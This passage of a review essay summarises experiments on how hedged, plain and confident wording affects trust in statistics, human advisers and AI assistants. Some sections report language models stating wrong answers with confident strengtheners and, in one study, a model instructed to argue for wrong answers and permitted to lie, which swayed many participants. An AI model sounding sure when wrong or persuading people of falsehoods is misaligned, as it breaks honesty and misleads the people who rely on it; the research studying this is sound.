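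More worryingly, readers hardly responded to the amount of uncertainty. In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", but none of these changes significantly affected how uncertain people thought the number was. The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide without more context. That can't be the whole explanation, because "a lot higher or lower" needs no context.

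Small differences in format mattered more. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news story about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" had no detectable effect on trust in the number. Adding "(±99,000)", which contains the same information, reduced trust by about a third of a standard deviation. Giving a range without the central figure also reduced it. "An estimated 116,000" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty either. None of the formats significantly reduced trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures.

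The fourth experiment used migration figures, a more contested subject, and a sample chosen to represent the UK population. Again, the explicit verbal statement was the only format that reduced trust in the number, and no format reduced trust in its source. People who disliked immigration trusted both the number and its source less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

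The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, readers of a live article about the labour market saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". A survey attached to the article was answered by 1,531 people. Those who saw the range considered the rate slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others did. This is good evidence that a range does little harm to trust in ordinary news, but weaker evidence about hedging in general, because the readers chose to take part, already thought well of the statisticians, and never saw the "higher or lower" statement that had caused most of the loss of trust in the earlier experiments.

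### Follow-ups in more countries

Early in the pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. In a second study, the researchers asked 2,309 people in the UK about current or predicted deaths. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations, compared with people who saw the figure alone.

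| Experiments | Range: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Verbal: trust in number | Verbal: trust in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first four combined | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | not significant | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | not significant | not significant | −0.25 | not significant |

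In each study, the verbal statement reduced trust more than the range did, and trust in the number fell more than trust in its source. The verbal statement had a much smaller effect in the later studies, and trust in the source never fell by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty increased trust.

The wider literature also has many null results. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 found no effect individually, and the seven studies without major design flaws also showed no overall effect. A large general penalty for admitting uncertainty therefore seems unlikely, though most of the studies used invented situations with no real speaker. The studies also didn't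 all make the same comparison, because some control messages expressed certainty while others were plain statements that left the uncertainty out.

Other reviewers find small effects that depend on the type of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found that admitting gaps in knowledge increased credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly reduced it.

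### When stated uncertainty does cost trust

An average effect near zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that stated uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence agreed with what people already believed and raised it when the evidence contradicted those beliefs. People apparently don't want to hear doubts about evidence that supports their side. In the migration experiment, however, prior attitudes made no difference to how people reacted, and it isn't clear why the results conflict.

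Ranges have also done harm in some experiments. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe a study in which people found a messenger less credible when the risk of side effects from an acne drug was given as a range. A local doctor who gave a fairly narrow range did not lose credibility, but a drug company did. In another study, people relied more on someone's estimate of the calories in food when it was a narrow range than when it was a single number or a wide range. That is a sensible response, but width made little difference in the unemployment experiment or when people predicted other people's survey answers.

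Caveats that come with a reason may earn more trust than bare expressions of doubt. When college students read news stories about cancer research, they trusted the scientist more if she pointed out the limits of her own study. People recruited in shopping malls didn't trust her more, although they did find the journalist more credible. But in a study about long COVID, a scientist lost trust after calling a result "of limited significance", perhaps because the phrase made readers wonder why the result was reported.

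Most of these experiments end before participants learn whether the claim was right. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux and colleagues had participants hear a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then later showed them evidence that it worked less well. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people who had heard about the uncertainty at the start. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion with 800 people, using a case where a health authority had denied a vaccine's side effect. These results resemble those of the mock trials, in which jurors forgave a mistake the witness had been unsure about. An experiment that measures trust only once, straight after the announcement, will miss this benefit.

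A careful claim may reach fewer readers than a bold one, even if it is just as credible. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, examined more than two million posts and ran an experiment. They found that people shared science messages less when the messages expressed more uncertainty.

### Numbers against words, the world against the speaker

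Precise uncertainty about the world does seem to cost less trust than vague doubt about oneself. But the two differ both in how precise they are and in where they place the doubt. The results suggest that both matter:

| | Doubt about the world | Doubt about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| In numbers | "57% chance": better than a flat prediction. Range around a statistic: little or no loss | "I am 57% confident": no loss |
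| In words | "More likely": no loss. "It could be somewhat higher or lower": some loss | "I am not sure, but": loss |

Numbers did reasonably well in both columns, so precision probably matters a lot. It also seems to matter whether the speaker attributes the doubt to the event or to their own judgment, since "57% chance" beat a flat prediction while "57% confident" only matched it. Impersonal wording has an advantage even when the speaker has no doubt, according to *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024). However, the four cells combine ball games with government statistics, and the difference between these subjects may matter. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) predicted that experts gain credibility from ranges when an outcome is random and lose it when the answer is knowable. That would explain why ranges helped a little in sport and hurt a little with statistics.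 The UK study of COVID-19 deaths is evidence against this prediction, because uncertainty had the same effect on trust for current deaths as for predicted ones.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Gaertig and Simmons asked for ratings that cover both the advice and the adviser, while van der Bles and colleagues asked about the number and its source separately. An adviser who says "I'm not sure" may be rated lower because her prediction seems weak, because she seems incompetent, or both, and a combined rating can't separate these reasons. Which adviser a client chooses is another outcome, because a client can prefer the more honest of two advisers without being much influenced by what either says.

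None of these measures is the same as user confidence, the probability a person assigns to the claim. Someone who thinks the Cubs have a 57% chance and someone who thinks they have a 99% chance will both pick the Cubs. A study that counts picks will record both as following the advice, even though the first person has reason to bet much less on it.

A message can persuade people more even when they trust it less. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared balanced messages with persuasive ones on nuclear power and vaccines. People who read the persuasive message about nuclear power rated the information as less trustworthy than readers of the balanced message did, but they supported nuclear power more strongly. Readers of the two vaccine messages were equally willing to be vaccinated.

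## Medical answers that begin "I'm not sure, but"

The experiments so far had human speakers, but chatbots can use the same two kinds of hedge, first-person ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal ("It's not clear, but"). Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, compared the two in a randomised experiment with 404 people in the United States. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They also recorded whether people ended up with the right answer, which the studies of trust in statistics did not.

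### Eight questions and four wrong answers

Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether spironolactone is FDA-approved for treating acne. It isn't, though doctors sometimes prescribe it for that. Kim and colleagues picked questions that few people could answer from memory and that a quick search wouldn't settle. Participants could use any source they liked. One group of 114 people worked without an AI, while the other 290 also saw an answer, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI system A".

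The answers were lightly edited versions of ones the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so they reflect AI search as it was more than three years ago. Because the researchers selected questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong, the 50% accuracy rate is not an estimate of how accurate Copilot was.

In the control group, every answer was a plain statement that began with "Yes" or "No". In the first-person group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the impersonal group, half began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge for each participant. They did not change the rest of the text, so even hedged answers stated their supporting facts without qualification.

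| Measure | Control | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final answer is right | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group. First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less, trust its answers less and get more questions right. They also made people less willing to use the system. One participant said the system was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could ...". Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement, accuracy and confidence, and none of these effects were statistically significant.

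People without the AI did best and were faster, taking 1.57 minutes per question against 2.13 in the control group. They drew on their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the control group. An AI that is wrong half the time can easily be worse than none, especially if it stops people from searching. Average confidence in the final answer was between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 in all four groups, even though the control group got the most answers wrong.

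### How random hedges improved accuracy

The researchers placed the hedges at random rather than on the answers most likely to be wrong, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one. A rational listener who knew this would ignore the hedges, as in the earlier example. But the participants didn't know it, and most of them trusted the system too much to begin with. The control group accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers, even though everyone who saw its answers had read a notice that the answers could be inaccurate.

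When an AI is right half the time, someone who rejects its answers at random loses as many right answers as they avoid wrong ones. To benefit from rejecting answers, participants had to find out from another source which ones were wrong, and the hedges seem to have prompted some of them to look. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

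Others may just have read more closely, because some of the wrong answers contained clues. One question was whether Benadryl has more antihistamine than Rhinocort. The AI answered no, but then described Benadryl's active ingredient as an antihistamine and Rhinocort's as a steroid. Another was whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella. The AI answered "Yes", then said it is a serious side effect, which doesn't mean it is common. The hedge may have had an unintended advantage in that case, since it replaced the "Yes" and left a sentence that no longer answered the question.

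Kim and colleagues also analysed the right and wrong AI answers separately. They hadn't planned this analysis, and all its figures for wrong answers depend on the same four errors. The table shows how often participants ended up with the right answer.

| Group and type of answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92.9% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 52.0% |
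| Impersonal group, unhedged | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

In both groups, hedges helped people catch more of the AI's wrong answers but also led them to reject more of its right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two effects nearly cancelled out. In the first-person group, participants got 75.7% of questions right when the AI's answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't.

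Most of the 9-point gain over the control group can't have come from the hedged answers, because participants did almost as well on the others. Seeing "I'm not sure" on half of the answers apparently made people more careful with all of them. That caution was right for a system that was wrong half the time, but it could do harm if the system were reliable.

### "I'm not sure" against "It's not clear"

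In a direct comparison of first-person and impersonal hedges, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. Agreement, accuracy and confidence in the AI's answers did not. People often cite the experiment as evidence that first-person hedges work better, but the support for this is weaker than it looks. First-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges and impersonal hedges didn't, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two kinds of hedge.

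The pattern is reversed for individual answers, where the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. It significantly reduced agreement with the answer it introduced, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the drop from 79.5% to 73.4% with a first-person hedge was not significant.

All of these results fit the idea that an impersonal hedge makes people doubt the answer, while a first-person hedge makes them doubt the system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the impersonal group got 32.8% right, about the same as the control group's 33.0%, so their caution seems to have been confined to hedged answers. The first-person group got 43.6% right. Participants' explanations for the hedges also fit this idea. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question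 (51.5% against 41.3%). However, nobody planned or tested these comparisons, so the idea needs its own experiment.

If it's right, the better wording depends on the system. A developer might want users to doubt every answer if the system is unreliable on all kinds of questions. If the system is mostly reliable and the developer can tell roughly which answers are unreliable, the developer would want users to doubt only those.

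A few participants suspected that the system hedged to seem human, to avoid blame for mistakes, or to comply with a rule against giving medical advice, rather than because it was unsure. Users who think this have little reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than any other.

The direction of the first-person effect may seem surprising, since the marketing research mentioned earlier found that human speakers persuade better when they hedge in the first person. Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person wording makes people pay more attention to whatever the speaker is expressing. It would therefore make a mostly encouraging statement like "I think this will probably work" more persuasive and a warning like "I'm not sure" stronger. They add that, for the same reason, "I'm sure" from an AI could increase overreliance.

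### A system that is right 95% of the time

Half of the AI's answers in the study were wrong, so there were many errors that a hedge could lead users to question. Kim and colleagues measured users' accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers. Weighting those rates 95 to 5 instead of 50 to 50 gives a rough estimate of how the same random hedges might affect users of a system that is right on 95% of questions.

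If the AI were right 95% of the time, the control group would score 0.95 × 88.5 + 0.05 × 33.0 = 85.7%. The first-person group as a whole got 90.2% of questions right when the AI was right and 47.8% when it was wrong, so it would score 0.95 × 90.2 + 0.05 × 47.8 = 88.1%. The gain from hedging would shrink from 8.9 points to 2.4. Even 2.4 is probably an overestimate, because most of it comes from a 1.7-point difference on questions the AI answered correctly, which could easily be chance. Without that difference, the gain would be 0.05 × (47.8 − 33.0) = 0.7 points. This smaller gain would disappear if one user in ten found the hedges so off-putting that they stopped using the system and searched on their own.

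Comparing hedged with unhedged answers inside the first-person group gives a loss:

- Unhedged: 0.95 × 92.9 + 0.05 × 43.6 = 90.4%
- Hedged: 0.95 × 89.2 + 0.05 × 52.0 = 87.3%

For every 1,000 answers, a hedge would lead people to reject about 35 more right ones and catch about 4 more wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer would have to be more than eight times as bad as rejecting a right one for this to be worthwhile. That may be true of a question about drug interactions, but probably not of most things people ask. By the same method, impersonal hedges would cost about 10 points. (The paper also gives the 92.9% as 92.2%, which would make the loss from first-person hedges 2.4 points instead of 3.1.)

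By these figures, adding first-person hedges at random improves accuracy only if the system is right less than about 69% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%.

The two methods disagree because one compares hedged answers with those given to a control group that never saw a hedge, while the other compares them with unhedged answers within the same group. People outside the control group saw hedges on half of the answers and may have taken the lack of one as a sign of confidence. They did accept unhedged right answers slightly more often than the control group did. The comparison with the control group is more relevant to a company deciding whether to add hedges to a system that has none. If the system already hedges often, the comparison within a group is a better guide to the effect of one more hedge.

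Neither result is a forecast, because people would probably learn to trust a system that was right 95% of the time more than these participants trusted theirs, and four wrong answers are a small sample of the errors an AI can make. But the calculation shows how much the benefit of indiscriminate caution depends on the error rate. Someone who copied every answer from a 95%-accurate system would score higher than any of the groups above.

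### When hedging might raise trust

A hedge could also backfire by making an AI seem honest and therefore more believable. There is a hint of this in Kim and colleagues' end-of-study questionnaire. Asked whether the system was truthful, the impersonal group gave it 3.85 out of 5, the first-person group 3.60 and the control group 3.45. The gap between the impersonal and control groups is about two and a half times its standard error, but this was one of 16 such items, and the groups' overall beliefs about the system's trustworthiness did not differ significantly. Even if the impersonal group did think the system more truthful, they didn't agree with its answers any more often.

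In 2025, Xu, Song and Lee reported a clearer benefit from moderate uncertainty. They had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a language model whose wording expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the model was.

The implications for hedging depend on what "medium" means. Their summary describes the medium level as "expressed in plain text". If those suggestions had neither hedges nor strengtheners, people trusted plain statements more than either kind of marked statement, much as the witness who made plain statements in the mock trials was more credible than the one who combined "I think" with "definitely". That would be consistent with Kim and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to use a system that made plain statements than one that said "I'm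 not sure". If the medium level did include mild hedges, the result would suggest that a little hedging raises trust. The study is smaller, with about 52 people for each level of uncertainty. Players of a word game also can't look up the right answer, so a hedge can't help them in the way it seems to have helped the people who answered medical questions.

### Uncertainty shown in other ways

Interpreting null results also requires checking what participants saw. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people in the Netherlands a video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency. One group learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability, a second read that it was about 75% correct, and a third read this and also saw colours marking how certain each piece of information was. Neither the accuracy figure nor the colours significantly affected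 trust.

The study is larger than Kim's, but it tested percentages and colours instead of hedges, and the participants watched someone else use the chatbot. Many also missed the information. Only 48% to 63% of those who received it, depending on the group, said afterwards that they had. The information may also have been close to what they already believed. Participants who had no information put the chatbot's reliability at about 69% on average, and those who had read the 75% figure put it at 70% to 73%. A message that confirms what people already think shouldn't change how much they trust a system, so this null result is weak evidence about hedging.

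*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, June 2026) is a closer follow-up to the medical experiment. Its 192 participants received eight medical questions modelled on Kim's, and the AI was again right on half of them. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to the best current models. The experiment also conveyed uncertainty through scores and highlighting instead of hedges. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The control group saw the answer alone.

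None of the three displays made people more accurate. The control group got 65.7% of questions right, and the others between 61.7% and 64.8%. Highlighting words, the most detailed warning, increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw scores for each reasoning step did fewer web searches and clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group. Displays of uncertainty can prompt checking, but these people may have felt that the answers had already been checked.

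These participants may have shown no improvement because they were more careful from the start. When the answers displayed no uncertainty, they accepted about half of the wrong ones and did their own internet search about half the time. Kim's control group accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers and searched 19% of the time. Many of the more careful participants said they already knew from experience that AI makes mistakes. If users in general have become warier since 2023, a hedge would have less room to help. But the two experiments can't establish a trend. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited only people with degrees and put a Google search panel next to the questions, and either could explain the extra caution.

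Repeating Kim's design with verbal hedges, a stronger model and a realistic error rate would be more conclusive. The study should also track whether people check the answers, since the benefit of a random hedge seems to depend on that.

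## Assistants that sound sure and are wrong

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put exam questions to nine models from 2023. At most 5% of the answers included any expression of confidence, whether a hedge or a strengthener, unless the prompt asked for one. When it did, the models used strengtheners more often than hedges, and 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. The researchers traced this reluctance to hedge to training on human preferences. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also tested how people react to the wording itself, and those reactions depend much less on the model.

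### Plain statements pass for confident ones

Twenty-five people in the United States played a trivia game with an imaginary AI called Marvin. Each saw 106 questions about the capitals of countries, which the researchers took from the hardest on a quiz site so that few people would know the answers. Participants saw only the first words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later. They had little besides this wording on which to base their choice.

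They relied on 89.4% of the replies with strengtheners, 86.3% of the plain statements and 9.5% of the hedged replies. So people treated "The answer is" almost exactly like "I'm certain it's". Here are some of the individual phrases, where one person makes a difference of 4 percentage points:

| Marvin's opening words | Share who relied on him |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's" | 4% |
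| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

First-person and impersonal hedges did equally badly, but this is a poor test of how they differ, because both phrases include "maybe" and hardly anyone relied on either. The gap between "probable" and "likely" is harder to explain, because the two words mean nearly the same thing, yet 17 people relied on one and 6 on the other. "Probably" also did unexpectedly badly in the sports experiments, where "more likely" did an adviser no harm.

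If a speaker hedges whenever she has doubts, it can be sensible to read her plain statements as confident. Marvin's players saw plain statements mixed in with dozens of hedged ones, so they had some reason to think he worked this way. A chatbot that never hedges gives users no reason to read its plain statements as confident, because it makes them whether or not it is likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a chatbot like this, so their 86% may not apply exactly.

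### Five early mistakes

In the second part of the study, players saw Marvin's whole answer and found out after each of 50 rounds whether it was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got no points for looking the answer up instead. Half of the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin, or never did, would finish with zero.

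Three new groups of 25 people each played a different version. In the calibrated version, Marvin used strengtheners when he was right and hedges when he was wrong. In the overconfident version, he also gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. One was "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" (it is Port Vila). In the underconfident version, he instead hedged five right answers in those rounds. The last 30 rounds were calibrated in all three versions.

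| Version | Right decisions, rounds 1–20 | Right decisions, rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident at first | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident at first | 66% | 98% |
| Trusting every strengthener and no hedge, in either version | 75% | 100% |

The last row is a calculation for comparison. Players of the calibrated version made the right decision in 97% of all rounds, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% of the strengtheners and about 1% of the hedges.

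In the overconfident version, players accepted 73% of the wrong answers that came with strengtheners. That is overreliance, but not necessarily bad judgement. About 66% of the early answers with strengtheners were right, so relying on one gained 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average. A player who knew this record, but not the capitals, should have relied on all of them, while actual players relied on 81%.

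In the later rounds of this version, Marvin hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, yet players still got 14% of the decisions wrong. They had begun to rely on about 9% of the hedged answers. If half of the later answers were wrong, that explains 4.5 of the 14 percentage points. The other 9.5 points must come from right answers that players turned down, about one in five. The lasting effect of overconfidence in this game was therefore mostly underreliance. This fits the mock trials, where one confident error damaged the rest of a witness's testimony.

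Players recovered almost completely from early underconfidence, perhaps because they could trust answers with strengtheners and look up the rest without losing a point. Players of the overconfident version lost points whenever they followed it on one of the five errors.

These groups are very small. With five wrong answers for each of 25 players, the 73% is based on 125 decisions. That would leave it uncertain by about 8 points either way even if every decision were independent, and decisions by the same person are not. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who weren't paying attention, which could also have excluded those Marvin misled most. A few players could also explain most of the gap between 98% and 86%. Someone who gives up on Marvin and looks everything up is right half the time, so if six of the 25 did this in the later rounds, they would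 account for nearly all of it. Giving up didn't reduce their pay, because pay didn't depend on the score. But Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with numerical confidence, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, that also found lasting harm from early overconfidence.

### Confident errors in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used the same kind of trivia task with bilingual speakers. They recruited 45 people each for French, German and Japanese, and each person answered 30 questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants again saw only the start of the reply. On average across the four languages, they relied on 65% of the strengtheners, well below the 89% in the first study, so the level depends on who takes part and which phrases they see. Participants again relied on plain statements at least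 as often as on strengtheners.

Reliance does no harm when the answer is right, so the researchers multiplied it by an error rate to get what they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of answers with strengtheners that are wrong × share of strengtheners that people rely on

When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used a strengthener (a phrase expressing confidence) in English, it was wrong 11.26% of the time. Participants relied on 66.34% of English strengtheners. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of about 7.5% that an answer is wrong and a user relies on it, or about 75 out of every 1,000 confident answers.

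| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | GPT-4o: wrong when using a strengthener | GPT-4o: risk | Llama-3.1-8B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 25.2% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 34.2% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 55.0% |

Japanese has the highest risk for both models, although GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so a hedge in Japanese is a weaker sign of doubt, like a polite "I think" from an employee to a manager. Translating English hedges word for word would probably give Japanese users too weak a warning.

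The table's ranking of languages is less secure than it looks, because the risk it gives applies only to answers that contain a strengthener. GPT-4o used one in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. Across all answers, the chance that a user relies on a confident error is therefore 0.42 × 7.47% = 3.1% in English and 0.53 × 9.55% = 5.1% in German. In Japanese, 59% of the answers were hedged, so at most 41% could contain a strengthener, and the chance is at most 0.41 × 11.72% = 4.8%. German users therefore face a higher risk from answers with strengtheners than Japanese users do.

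The multiplication also combines two different tasks. The error rates come from exam questions, using prompts that made the model express confidence, while the reliance rates come from geography questions with the answers hidden. Multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. In the overconfident version of Marvin's game, where players could see the answers, they relied on 81% of all answers with strengtheners and 73% of the wrong ones, so the assumption is only a little pessimistic.

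### What a track record changes

Marvin's players learned the truth after every round, but people who ask a chatbot for facts often never do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments that compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and gave their confidence in each answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say on which day it is half as big as on day 10 (the answer is day 9). They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser and answered those again. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the model which answer to argue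 for and allowed it to lie.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers measured how often the participant switched. The experiments differed in these ways:

- Experiment 1 had 123 students, who found out the right answer after each conversation. The last question was one they had been very unsure about.
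- Experiment 2 had 128 students and no feedback, but was otherwise the same.
- Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. The last question was the one they had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser was always wrong. Half of the students had no conversation and just saw a message that read "The correct answer is", followed by the answer.
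- Experiment 4 recruited adults online and always gave feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant who had instructions to persuade them. The last question was one they had been confident about, rightly or wrongly.

The table shows how often the adviser won the last conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
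|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

An AI's track record made a large difference when people got feedback on its answers. Without feedback it made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The human advisers gained little from a good record, perhaps because they sometimes argued badly for right answers.

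Students in the first experiment who got feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still adopted its answer 61% of the time. They were so unsure of these questions that the researchers would have expected 40% to switch by chance, so the adviser still had some influence. Prior experience could explain part of this. Suppose a student has seen chatbots get nine answers out of ten right. If she adds the adviser's four errors to that record, the total is 9 right answers out of 14, and she should still think its next answer has a 64% chance of being right. Reliance also started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, before it had any track record, compared with 50% for human advisers.

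The design made it unusually hard to learn which adviser to trust without feedback. The researchers chose early questions so that students had been confidently right about half of them and confidently wrong about the other half. The always-right adviser agreed with the right answers and disputed the wrong ones, and the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Each adviser therefore agreed with a student twice and disagreed twice, so a student who didn't know which of her answers were right could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments. On these trick questions, even answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. On subjects where people's confident beliefs are usually right, an assistant that was always wrong would contradict them far more often, giving them better grounds for suspicion.

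People did respond to the arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with a student on an early question, it persuaded the student 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But students who had resisted the false arguments trusted the adviser no less in the last conversation. They seem to have rejected individual claims without drawing any conclusion about the adviser.

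People's confidence in their own answers also mattered. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't affect the comparison. They found that when people were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was almost no more likely to win if it was arguing for the truth. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to, mostly because people who were confidently right were hard to talk out of their answers. People tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and those may be the questions on which they are least protected against false answers. Participants who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than the rest.

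None of the four experiments varied the adviser's expressed confidence, but the one-line messages in the third were plain statements. They changed only 17% of answers, compared with 42% for conversations, and far below the 86% reliance in Marvin's game. The difference from Marvin's game is probably due to what people already believed. Someone who is 95% sure of her answer needs more than a plain statement to change it, unlike someone who has no idea what the capital is.

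The students had no financial reason to be right, and five short chats are a small sample of anyone's experience with an assistant. An adviser that lies on instruction may argue differently from one that is honestly mistaken. Participants couldn't tell which they had, and rated error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Jones's students had to choose one of two answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments in which people could leave the answer blank or say that they didn't know. The experiments asked all 3,132 participants the same six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

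Some participants could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong. In one reply, it said without hedging that Monica drives a Fiat 500, when she actually drives a Toyota Aygo. The researchers chose questions about details that little text online describes so that the model would get them wrong.

| Study | People | Advice | Money at stake | "Don't know": no AI | "Don't know": AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
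|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | Recorded, shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
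| 4 | | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 1b repeated Study 1a with recorded answers because the live model had failed to respond to about 10% of requests. Study 2 added money and asked people how confident they were after each question. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings, in case they had encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the money before every question. Study 4 removed the choice of whether to see the advice.

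Access to the AI had a large effect in every comparison. The test results for studies 1a and 1b imply differences of roughly 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. People also got fewer answers right with the AI, so some must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it.

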